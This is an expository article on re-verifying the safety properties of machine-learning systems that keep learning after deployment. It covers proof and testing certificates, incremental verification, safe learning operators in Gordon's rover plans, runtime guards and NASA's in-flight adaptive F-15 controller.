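# Re-verifying safety properties after an agent keeps learning in deployment

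## What a safety certificate covers, and how further learning can void it

Before engineers release a machine-learning system whose mistakes could injure people, they usually check its safety by proof or testing. The result applies to the system as it was when they checked it. If the system keeps learning after release, its parameters, plans or memory change, and the result may no longer hold. Re-verification means checking, after a change, that the system still meets its safety requirements.

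Developers long avoided the problem by freezing their systems after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this habit "train-then-fix" and cite AlphaGo, which did not learn during the 2016 match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Some commercial systems now keep learning after release. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from its users' reactions, and its developers complete a cycle of release and data collection in one and a half to two hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed an algorithm that matches drivers with riders and updates itself from the results as they come in. A bad code suggestion rarely injures anyone, but a safety check that takes a day is little use for a system that changes every two hours, because the version it checked will already have been replaced.

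### A property and its certificate

A property is a precise statement about behaviour that must always hold. For neural networks, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard form: whenever the input x is in a set X, the output f(x) is in a set Y. A certificate is a proof or statistical result showing that a particular version of a system has a property under stated assumptions.

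A network with a single unit illustrates this. The unit takes a number x between 0 and 1, such as a sensor reading, and computes y = max(0, wx + b), which could control how far a valve opens. Training sets two parameters, the weight w and the bias b. The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and large networks chain together many such units. The safety property is that y never exceeds 1.

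Suppose training ends at w = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Because w is positive, the output is greatest at x = 1, where it equals 0.8. This proves that the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x between 0 and 1.

Testing gives a weaker guarantee. If training had ended at w = 0.81 instead, the maximum would be 1.01, so the unit would be unsafe, but only for readings above about 0.988. A tester who tried 100 random readings would have a 29 percent chance of missing all the unsafe ones.

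*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) bounds the true failure rate from such a test using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. If each of N independent test cases is scored 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, then with confidence 1 − β the true failure rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/β) / (2N)). At 95 percent confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.2 for 10,000. Passing all 1,000 tests therefore supports the claim that at most 3.9 percent of cases fail, but not that none do. Even this weaker claim depends on drawing the test cases from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use.

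A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it is flawed. A check is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. For the single unit, a crude check might add the absolute values of w and b and approve if the sum is at most 1. This check is sound because the output can never exceed that sum, but it is not complete. A unit with w = −0.5 and b = 0.6 fails with a sum of 1.1, though its output never exceeds 0.6. Some practical tools also reject some safe networks in order to run faster, as Liu and colleagues explain.

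A verification method can also be sound on paper but unsound in code. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fourth-placed tool in this annual contest gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, while the winner gave one. In addition, many methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a verdict very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

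### The system, the environment and the property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be verified. A certificate covers that combination, and a change in any of the three can void it.

Learning changes the system, so the original certificate no longer covers it. If an update raises w from 0.6 to 0.75, the maximum output becomes 0.95 and the property still holds. If the update raises w to 0.9 instead, the maximum becomes 1.1 and the property fails. Someone has to recalculate the maximum after the update to find out which case applies.

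The environment can change while the parameters stay the same. If a new sensor gives readings up to 1.5, the original unit, still at w = 0.6 and b = 0.2, can output up to 1.1. The safety property can change too. If the operator lowers the valve's limit from 1 to 0.75, a unit with a maximum output of 0.8 becomes unsafe.

Freezing a system does not preserve its certificate, because the environment can still change. Behdin and colleagues point to ageing hardware, seasonal variation, market shifts and revised regulations, which continue whether or not the system learns. A system can also alter its own environment. Each match that Lyft's algorithm makes moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. A learner that starts to act differently may therefore produce inputs that nobody considered when writing the proof. Seshia and colleagues recommend that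 designers write down a proof's assumptions about the environment in a form that the system can monitor while it runs. For the single unit, the system could sound an alarm when x leaves the range from 0 to 1.

Two numbers, w and b, describe the single unit completely. A modern AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, consists of more than its weights. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts skills, memories, prompts and learned parameters as parts of an agent's persistent state. The tools the agent can call also belong on the list. An agent for an online shop might save a note that leaves out a check it should make before calling the refund tool. From then on it will issue refunds it should have refused, even though its weights have not changed. The same can happen to the single unit if it also has a stored number m, so that it computes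 y = max(0, wx + b + m). A certificate that assumes m = 0 no longer applies when m changes, and the property fails once m passes 0.2, even though w and b are the same.

### Checking again

Engineers have four broad ways to respond to such changes. They can check the new version, allow only changes they know to be safe, test each update on a sample, or put a guard around the running system.

Checking the new version is the most direct option. A sound and complete check accepts every safe update and rejects every unsafe one, so it allows the update to w = 0.75 and blocks the update to w = 0.9. This takes one addition for the single unit, but can take a great deal of computation for large networks because of their ReLUs. Each unit is either active and passes its value through, or inactive and outputs zero. Fixing the state of every unit makes the network linear and easy to analyse, but n units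 have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. They showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm still proved several properties, because in practice it could ignore many of the units.

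The tools have improved a great deal since then, but Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". The best tool of 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the contest's main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Many of the problems are also narrow, covering only whether a classifier keeps its answer when each pixel of a single image changes slightly.

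One contributor to the contest ran 60,000 such checks, 10,000 on each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. The 2,994 checks that ran out of time without an answer took almost 35 days of computing on their own, and a developer who re-verified from scratch would need a similar amount of computing time after every update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that the delay may be unacceptable, or that the data needed for a full revalidation may be unavailable.

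Incremental re-verification reduces computation by reusing parts of the earlier proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a proof that stores, for each layer of the network, a set containing every value the layer can produce. After an update, they check separately whether each layer still maps the stored set before it into the stored set after it. If every layer passes, the original conclusion still holds. The checks are small and can run in parallel on several computers.

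The stored sets are usually larger than necessary, and this slack makes it possible to reuse the old proof. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof requires a value inside the network to stay at or below 12. The environment then changes, and the maximum input rises from 1 to 1.1. A quick estimate gives a new upper bound of 12.4 for the value, which seems to break the proof. An exact calculation over just the first two layers gives 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

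Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. The new check took between 0.16 and 5.27 percent of the original time when the range of inputs grew, and between 4.19 and 37.52 percent when the weights changed. These figures come from four cases and cover only the last part of the network, because the tools of the time could not handle the whole. For changed weights, the figures count only the slowest of the subproblems run in parallel, so the total computing time was higher. The method is also not guaranteed to save time, since in the worst case no part of the old proof can be reused and the whole check has to start over.

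Re-verification also requires deciding which parts of a larger system an update affects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests looking at the boundaries between components. If an updated component still meets its interface specification, a local check may be enough, but a changed boundary can invalidate several claims elsewhere. Repairing a component that fails a check changes it again. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that retraining alters a controller's behaviour everywhere and may add new failures. They instead patch only the regions of behaviour that led to the failure and leave the rest of the controller unchanged.

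### Avoiding a full check

Some changes can be proved safe in advance. A safe learning operator is a kind of change that provably preserves a whole class of properties, so no check is needed after it. For the single unit, lowering w or b is such an operator, because neither change can raise the output. The learner can lower them any number of times but can never raise them, which could rule out most of what it needs to learn.

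A certified region is more flexible. It is a set of parameter values around the current ones, all of which provably have the property. If w and b can each move by at most r from their current values of 0.6 and 0.2, the output is largest when both increase by r. It then reaches (0.6 + r) + (0.2 + r) = 0.8 + 2r, which is at most 1 as long as r is no more than 0.1. One calculation therefore covers every future version with w between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. If an update would leave the region, projection moves the parameters to the nearest point inside, so w = 0.9 becomes w = 0.7.

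The drawback is that projection can also change a safe version. The version with w = 0.75 and b = 0.2 is safe, but it lies outside the region, so projection pulls w back to 0.7. A region that fixes b at 0.2 and lets w range from 0.4 to 0.8 would include this version, but the learner could then no longer adjust b. The hard part of the method is finding a region that is large in the directions the learner will later need.

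Many training methods only discourage large changes to important parameters. *SafeAdapt* (2026) distinguishes these methods from certified regions because a penalty on change gives no formal guarantee. A certified region gives one, but only for the environment that the proof assumed. For example, if readings reach 1.1, a unit at the corner of the region, with w = 0.7 and b = 0.3, outputs 1.07.

When a system is too large for any proof, an update gate can use statistics instead. The gate runs each proposed version on a sample of cases and allows the update only if the estimated failure rate, plus a margin for chance, is low enough. It can miss rare failures, as happened at w = 0.81. The test may also fail to record what matters. In a simulated grid world described by Duan and colleagues, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updated versions of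 the agent reach it with the same score in the same number of steps, but one knocks the sushi out of place. A gate that measures only the score and the number of steps cannot distinguish between them, whatever threshold its designers choose.

Duan and colleagues search for a second update that produces the same test evidence as the proposed one but visibly different behaviour, and a language model then compares the two runs. This raised the average probability that a harmful update receives a higher risk score than a harmless one from 0.762 to 0.940 in the grid worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 in customer-service conversations. They caution that preferring one update to another does not certify either as safe.

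A runtime guard is a separate, fixed component that monitors the learning system's output and overrides the system when it nears a limit, without restricting what it learns. For the single unit, the guard could replace any output above 1 with 1. This would work for both the bad update to w = 0.9 and the new sensor with readings up to 1.5, and nobody would need to know which had occurred. *SafeAdapt* acknowledges that such guards can guarantee safety even after unrestricted learning.

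The valve is an easy case, however, because the guard can correct the output at the last moment. Kresse and colleagues object that the action that led to a violation may have come many steps earlier. A guard that brakes only when a car is about to touch a wall acts too late. It has to keep the car out of every situation in which the car could no longer stop in time, so its designers need a correct model of how the car brakes. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, further learning can also disturb a monitor's calibration or its fit with the policy it supervises, so developers need to test each updated policy together with its guard.

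## Rovers that revise their own plans

Diana Gordon, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, developed the idea of a safe learning operator. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) studies agents that follow explicit plans, revise them after release, and must recheck them in the field, perhaps with little time. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human. That law is too general for a program to check, so Gordon works with narrower properties, such as "Never delete a user's file".

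### Plans made of states and transitions

Gordon's main example is a mission to another planet with a lander and two rovers. The far rover collects samples and passes them to a relay rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander transmits data to Earth. Each machine follows a finite-state plan, which consists of a fixed set of states and the transitions between them. A machine's current state determines which actions it may take. Its action, together with what the other machines do at the same moment, then determines its next state. The lander's plan looks like this:

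| Lander's state | Actions it may take | Next state if the relay rover is receiving | Next state if the relay rover is delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit or pause | Receiving after a transmission, Pausing after a pause | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

The far rover has two states, collecting and delivering, and the relay rover also has two, receiving and delivering. At each step, all three machines act at once, learn what the others did, and move to their next states. When a state permits several actions, the plan doesn't specify which one to take. For example, the lander might use its sensor readings to decide whether to transmit or pause. A proof about the plan holds however the machines make these choices.

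Gordon combines the three plans into a product plan, which describes everything the machines can do together. Each joint state lists one state for each machine, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of them. A joint transition exists only if some combination of actions satisfies the conditions in all three plans. Suppose the far rover is in its collecting state, the relay rover in its receiving state and the lander in its transmitting state. If the far rover delivers while the relay rover receives and the lander transmits, both rovers move to their delivering states and the lander moves to its receiving state.

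### Invariance and response

An invariance property forbids some action, or combination of actions, at every step. In the example, the relay rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then have to take in new data while sending old data. Gordon writes such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

□¬(relay rover delivers ∧ lander transmits)

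The symbol □ means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

A response property requires one event, the trigger, to lead eventually to another, the response. In the example, every delivery by the far rover must be followed by a reception at the lander:

□(far rover delivers → ◇ lander receives)

Here → means "implies" and ◇ means "now or at some later step".

Gordon defines the language of a plan S, written L(S), as the set of infinite action sequences that the plan permits. These are the sequences that start in an initial state and obey the conditions on the transitions. The plan has a property if every sequence in L(S) has it.

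Model checking automatically searches all the states a system can reach to find out whether a property holds. Engineers were already using it on safety-critical systems when Gordon wrote. In one case, it exposed an error that would have caused a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes to make the vibrations worse.

To check an invariance property, the model checker starts at the initial states, visits every joint state that the machines can reach, and looks for a forbidden action. In one of these states, reached by the joint step described above, the relay rover is in its delivering state while the lander is in its receiving state, so the lander cannot transmit.

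Response properties are harder to check because no single step can violate them. A violation is an infinite sequence in which a trigger occurs and the response never follows. Since the plan has finitely many states, any infinite sequence must revisit some of them, so the checker can look for loops. It adds a marker to each joint state to show whether a response is pending, then searches for a reachable loop on which the response stays pending throughout. If it finds none, the property holds. Gordon's general-purpose checker tracks only the first trigger in each sequence, but this made no difference in the experiments because the starting plans contained no triggers.

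The product plan for the rovers and lander passes both checks, but the response property is weaker than it sounds. In one of Gordon's example sequences, the far rover delivers and the lander takes its receive action in the same step, before the relay rover has delivered anything. This sequence satisfies the property even though no sample has reached the lander. The proof shows only that the lander will be ready to receive at some point after each delivery. The designers would have to write a stronger property to guarantee that samples arrive.

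### Changes that need no check

The agents in Gordon's framework learn with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes small random changes to plans and keeps the plans that perform well. Before release, the algorithm works on a population of plans, but in the field each agent has one plan and makes one change to it at a time.

Gordon defines fifteen learning operators, all built from four basic changes. An agent can delete a transition, or narrow its condition so that fewer actions trigger it. It can also add a transition, or widen an existing one's condition so that more actions trigger it. An agent can combine two of these changes to redirect an action, for example by removing it from the transition between states 1 and 2 and attaching it to a transition between states 1 and 3.

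Deleting or narrowing a transition preserves every property. Let S be the old plan and S′ the new one. Every sequence that S′ permits uses only transitions that S also allowed, so L(S′) is a subset of L(S). Because S passed its check, every sequence in L(S) has the property, and so does every sequence in L(S′).

Deleting a transition also preserves response properties, even when the transition is on the path from a trigger to its response. The deletion removes every sequence that used the transition, and the remaining sequences were all in the old plan, where every trigger was followed by its response.

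Gordon gives the example of a lander whose transmitter is damaged. The lander can remove the transmit action from its transmitting state, which leaves only the option to pause. Neither property needs to be checked again after this change.

Adding or widening a transition makes L(S) a subset of L(S′), so the new plan may permit sequences that nobody has checked. If the new transition lets the agent take a forbidden action, the plan violates an invariance property. Many additions are harmless, but the agent has to check each one.

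Redirecting an action can be safe for invariance. Suppose action z used to take the agent from state 1 to state 2 and now takes it to state 3. If state 1 already had a transition to state 3, or if state 3 is state 1 itself, then the agent could already take z in state 1 and could already reach state 3. The change therefore adds no actions in the states the agent can reach. None of those actions was forbidden before, so none is forbidden now. If neither condition holds, this argument fails, because state 3 may have been unreachable before and may permit a forbidden action.

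The same redirection can break a response property, because it can change the order of events. Gordon's counterexample uses the property that every a must eventually lead to d. In the original plan, action b takes the agent to state 2. There, action e keeps it in state 2, while action a takes it to state 3, from which d always follows. The agent then redirects a so that it also stays in state 2. The new plan permits b followed by endless repetitions of a, with no d, so the property fails even though the agent has gained no new action or state. For the same reason, Gordon cannot guarantee that response properties will still hold after applying an operator that can introduce a new endless repetition.

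### When each agent changes its own plan

These results apply when there is only one plan to change. That plan can belong to a single agent or be a product plan that all the agents share. In the shared case, the agent with the most computing power, such as the lander, revises the plan and sends copies to the others. Alternatively, the agents can keep separate plans and take turns revising them. After each change, the lander then has to rebuild the product plan to check properties that involve several agents.

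Deleting and narrowing remain safe, because removing a possibility from one agent's plan can only remove possibilities from the product plan. The lander does not have to rebuild the product plan to confirm this, so several agents can make such changes independently without any checking.

Redirecting an action loses its guarantee. In the original plan, the lander moves to its receiving state if it transmits while the relay rover receives. Suppose it learns to stay in its transmitting state instead. This makes no new state reachable in the lander's own plan. But in the product plan, the joint step described earlier now ends with both rovers in their delivering states and the lander still in its transmitting state. Gordon uses this example to show that the change makes a new joint state reachable. That state is dangerous because the relay rover can only deliver while the lander's table allows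 the lander to transmit, so the forbidden combination can happen at the next step.

Widening can also have a larger effect on the product than on the agent's own plan. Suppose one agent's transition requires joint action d and another agent's requires joint action b. No action satisfies both, so the product has no joint transition for the pair. If the first agent widens its condition to also accept b, the product gains that transition, which may lead to states that nobody has checked.

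In the table below, "check" means that the change may break the property, so the agents have to re-verify.

| Change | One plan, invariance | One plan, response | Separate plans, invariance | Separate plans, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition, or remove an action | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Redirect an action along an existing transition or back to the same state | Preserved | Check | Check | Check |
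| Redirect an action along a new transition | Check | Check | Check | Check |
| Add or widen a transition | Check | Check | Check | Check |

### Checking only what changed

Gordon developed incremental algorithms for the changes that do need a check, including one that rebuilds the product plan faster. Suppose three agents have 45 states each and there are 12 joint actions. The product plan then has 45³ = 91,125 joint states, and its table has about 1.09 million entries, one for each combination of joint state and action. If one agent changes the effect of one action in one of its states, the change affects only the joint states that include that state, so the algorithm updates only 45 × 45 = 2,025 entries.

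The search can start partway through the plan, at the joint states where the change applies, because a changed transition cannot affect anything that happens before an agent reaches it. The algorithm ignores any of these states that the earlier search never reached, follows the changed action from the others, and continues searching from there. For invariance properties, it can also skip states that the earlier search covered, because the order of events does not matter. Gordon shows that starting partway is sound for properties that look forward in time or ignore order. The argument does not cover properties that look backward, such as a rule that every delivery must come after a collection. In the worst case, the algorithm still has to search the whole product plan.

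After widening a transition in a single plan, the agent can re-verify the plan without a search, because the change makes no new state reachable. For an invariance property, the agent checks whether the state where the transition starts is reachable and whether any newly accepted action is forbidden. The change is unsafe if and only if both are true, so the test is sound and complete.

The corresponding test for a response property checks the actions that the transition accepted before. If at least one of them was not a response, no earlier trigger can have depended on this transition for its response, so the agent only has to confirm that the new actions are not triggers. If all the old actions were responses, an earlier trigger may have depended on them, so the agent must confirm that the new actions are responses and not triggers.

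For example, suppose every a must lead to d, and a certain transition accepts only d. If the agent widens the transition to accept c, it might take c and never reach d, so the test rejects the change. The test would reject the change even if another d always came later. It is therefore sound but not complete.

### The half-billion-fold speedup

Gordon tested the algorithms on five invariance properties and five response properties, with six runs for each property. The tests used random plans for three agents, with either 25 or 45 states per agent and 12 joint actions. The plans were adjusted to satisfy the property before learning began. All the programs ran on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. The table gives average times for the 45-state plans. In the first two rows, an agent made an arbitrary change to its own plan, and the times include rebuilding the product. In the last two rows, the agents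 shared one product plan and widened a transition in it.

| Change and property | Full check | Fastest incremental check | Approximate speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary change, invariance | 0.40 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 230 times |
| Arbitrary change, response | 0.77 seconds | 0.093 seconds | 8 times |
| Widening, invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | 100,000 times |
| Widening, response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds | 480 million times |

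Gordon's claim of a half-billion-fold speedup comes from the last row, and the figure is so high in large part because the baseline was slow. The full check took 48 minutes on average because it did not stop at the first violation. It listed an average of 12,553 violations per run, and each required a further search. When the agents made arbitrary changes, no violations occurred, and the full check for response properties took 0.77 seconds on plans of the same size. The fast test would be about 130,000 times faster than that, which is still a very large gain but thousands of times smaller than the one Gordon claimed.

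The gain also came entirely from avoiding the search. The incremental search that starts at the changed states took 2,424 seconds on the same widening problems, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the full check. An agent that has to search after a widening therefore saves little time when the change causes many violations.

The fast test trades accuracy for speed and raises many false alarms. It advised against 73 percent of the changes to the 45-state plans, and half of its verdicts on those plans were false alarms, compared with a third on the 25-state plans. Gordon argues that, in less time than one full check would take, an agent could use the test to try a long series of changes and adopt the first one that passes.

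That works well when many changes would serve the agent equally, but it helps less when the agent needs a particular one. The test rejects every widening that adds a trigger, so a rover that relied on it could never widen a transition to learn a new occasion to deliver. Gordon suggests running the slower search whenever the fast test rejects a change. This removes the false alarms and keeps all of the time saved on changes that pass.

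Gordon also programmed the rovers and lander as agents that evolve their plans together, and reports significant speedups but gives no figures for them.

### Safe plans that do nothing

An agent can satisfy every safety property by giving up its task. Each deletion is safe, so an agent could in principle delete transitions until L(S′) is empty. Every property would then hold because no sequence remains to violate it. Gordon requires the learner to check that some sequence remains, but leaves an efficient method to later work. Such a check would catch only the extreme case. The lander with the damaged transmitter would pass because it still has a plan that runs forever. That plan never transmits during a delivery, but it also never sends anything to Earth.

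Deletion can also leave an agent stuck. Suppose a plan allows only d after action a, and the agent deletes the transition for d. If it then takes a, it has no next step. L(S′) contains only infinite sequences, so it excludes this interrupted run, and the plan still satisfies the property that every a leads to d even though d never happens. Gordon rules this out by assuming that the learner keeps a transition for every situation the agent can meet. The guarantee for deletions is useful only if something enforces that assumption.

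When a check fails, the agent can try a different change or repair the plan, but Gordon does not provide a repair method. A full search returns a counterexample, which could help locate the fault, but the fast response test only marks the change as inadvisable. The framework also assumes that agents make changes one at a time, and it cannot handle probabilities or deadlines. "Eventually" could mean the next step or ten years later, which matters if the lander has limited battery life.

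The size of the product plan is a further obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Adding a fourth agent with 45 states would raise the number of joint states from 91,125 to about 4.1 million. By 1994, other researchers had used compression techniques to check a system with 10¹²⁰ states, but those techniques did not cover systems that keep changing.

### Rule lists and language-model agents

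Recent work has returned to controllers with explicit parts that a program can edit. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) studies how to repair controllers made of a finite set of rules. When a diagnostic test detects a failure, the method selects a predefined edit that adds a rule, deletes one or changes the rules' order of priority. It then tests the repaired controller in simulations not used to find the repair.

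Garrone tried this on a simplified inventory problem, in which a controller orders stock under financial constraints. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could fix them. Other edits helped in part, but the method rejected them because the repaired controller still broke a threshold or guardrail. One edit succeeded, correcting the volatile orders Garrone had caused by removing a rule that smoothed them out.

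This experiment also shows that deletion is safe only for some kinds of plan. In Gordon's plans, each transition gives an agent permission to do something, so deleting one leaves the agent with fewer options. The smoothing rule instead prevented swings in orders, so deleting it allowed them. An engineer who wants to use Gordon's theorem therefore has to establish that an edit shrinks the set of possible action sequences. Garrone's method judges the result of every kind of edit by simulation, which gives a weaker guarantee than model checking.

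*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) keeps formal verification and extends it to environments that involve chance. When conditions change, the system decides whether to keep its current controller, reuse another or build a new one. A language model writes new controllers as lists of rules, a verifier checks them against requirements about probability and the order of events, and the language model uses the results to repair rules that fail. The guarantee comes from the verifier, so it does not depend on the language model writing correct rules. Unlike a safe learning operator, this approach still requires checking each new controller.

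Neural networks have no transitions to delete. Training usually adjusts many weights slightly at once, and the new network may do things the old one never did. Gordon's subset argument therefore does not apply, and engineers have to use methods designed for networks, such as those tried on aircraft collision avoidance.

Some parts of a language-model agent can still resemble Gordon's plans. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates an agent's weights, which change through continuous optimisation, from its tools and its workflow graph, which sets out how the agent's steps fit together. If ordinary software enforces the graph, the language model can choose only among the tool calls that the graph permits. Removing a tool or a connection then preserves every property about the order of tool calls, for the same reason that deleting a transition does. This holds even if the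 language model has changed, because the proof covers every choice it could make.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. It notes that temporal logic can express the requirements for such agents, but verification is difficult when nobody knows the agent's policy in advance. A small mechanism can instead keep the agent within a safe set of states whatever policy it generates, so only the mechanism needs a proof. For a workflow graph, such a proof would cover which tools the agent calls and in what order, but not what it writes in those calls, so the agent could follow the permitted order and still send a refund to the wrong customer.

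## An aircraft controller that learns in flight

In early 2006, NASA test pilots began flying a modified F-15 fighter whose control system kept learning in flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help pilots keep control after damage that an aircraft's designers had not foreseen. Small neural networks could adjust their weights 80 times a second, far too often for anyone to verify each new set. The engineers relied instead on limits, monitors and a conventional control system that could take over within a fraction of a second.

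### What the networks corrected

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the control loop. The pilot's stick has no mechanical link to the control surfaces. A computer first works out how an aircraft that handles well would respond to the pilot's command, such as how fast it should roll. It then uses a simplified model of the F-15 to calculate which surface movements would produce that response. The model is never exact, so ordinary feedback compares the desired motion with the measured motion and corrects the difference.

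Damage can make the model so inaccurate that ordinary feedback no longer corrects well for its errors, and the neural networks then add a further correction. Roll, pitch and yaw (the nose's movement to the left or right) have one network each, with six, seven and ten inputs respectively, including commands and sensor readings. Each network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so everything the three networks have learned is stored in 23 weights.

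For a weight W and its input B, the learning rule is:

change in W = −G(ZB + L|Z|W) × 0.0125 seconds

Z is calculated from the difference between desired and measured motion. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weight towards zero to limit its growth. Suppose the aircraft starts to pitch whenever the pilot commands a roll. The pitch error then rises and falls with the roll command, so ZB keeps the same sign. The weight on the roll command therefore changes until the error shrinks, even if the network has no information about what broke.

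Each weight had a maximum size, and the networks ignored any error inside a "dead zone". To set the dead zones, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures and added 20 percent to the errors they saw. An undamaged F-15 would therefore rarely trigger any learning.

### Mixed results in flight

To simulate damage, the engineers used software to freeze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll. The engineers froze the surface at its trim position, where it sits in steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away. In other tests, they made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the angle of the oncoming air.

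In earlier simulations, Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues found that learning reduced unwanted vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40 percent after a stabilator froze.

In the flight tests, two pilots held a close formation with another aircraft and rated the F-15 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. The table gives their ratings for holding position precisely. Where Pilot B gave two ratings with learning on, the first is for pitch and the second for roll.

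| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot A's rating for the trim failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with learning off. The pilot had become familiar with the failure and was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally, which changed how pitch and roll affected each other. This makes it hard to tell how much the networks contributed.

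Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft oscillating. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch network. The weight had grown to 0.33, which reduced unwanted pitching as intended but distorted the response to roll commands. When they set it to zero in a model of the aircraft, the roll response looked normal again, but the unwanted pitching increased.

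A weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion by moving from −0.15 to −0.5. It barely changed, because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to prevent unnecessary learning, but it also blocked learning that the pilot needed. The earlier simulation could not have revealed this oscillation, because it used prerecorded stick movements instead of a pilot reacting to the aircraft.

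Learning worked better when the failure was in the canards. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. With one of the more severe canard failures, the margin was 17 degrees without learning and 46 degrees with it.

However, the weights changed again when the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft now followed the desired response more closely, but the stronger corrections reduced its stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth had calculated the improved margins by fixing the weights at their average values during one manoeuvre. Those figures therefore apply only to that set of weights, and the controller's margins could be different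 after the next manoeuvre.

The engineers later redesigned the networks. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that with the stabilator frozen at trim, ratings averaged 4 without learning, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the new ones. They caution that a definitive comparison would need more ratings. In a series of banking manoeuvres, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without learning and 7 with the new networks.

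One input to the original networks was the output of the ordinary feedback, which the computer calculated from the same error as the learning signal. The input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of four or five computing cycles, or about 50 to 60 milliseconds, made corrections late. This caused oscillations, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster. The redesign removed the feedback input, slowed learning during large commands and made unneeded weights decay.

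### What a Lyapunov proof guarantees

Both versions of the controller came with a Lyapunov stability proof, which, according to Burken and colleagues, guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Such proofs work by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that the system can never increase.

A simplified controller with one weight shows how this works. Let e be the error in the roll rate. After a failure, a measured signal b, such as the pilot's pitch command, disturbs the roll by θb, where θ is an unknown constant. The network tries to cancel the disturbance by subtracting wb, while ordinary feedback reduces the error at a rate k. With a dot for the rate of change, the error follows:

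ė = −ke + (θ − w)b

The designer chooses the learning rule ẇ = Geb and defines:

V = e²/2 + (θ − w)²/(2G)

V combines the current error with the distance between w and the correct weight. Its rate of change is:

V̇ = −ke² + (θ − w)be − (θ − w)be = −ke²

The learning rule makes the last two terms cancel, so V can never rise, however the pilot moves the stick. If e and w start at zero, V starts at θ²/(2G), so the error can never exceed |θ|/√G. For θ = 2 and G = 4, the error stays at or below 1 and the weight stays between 0 and 4. If b is bounded and does not change infinitely fast, the error also shrinks to zero over time. The weight may never reach θ, since it stops changing whenever the error or the signal is zero.

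This proof covers every weight that the learning rule can produce, so nobody has to check the weights one by one. In that respect it resembles Gordon's proof about deleting transitions from a rover's plan, but it shows only that the error and the weight stay within bounds.

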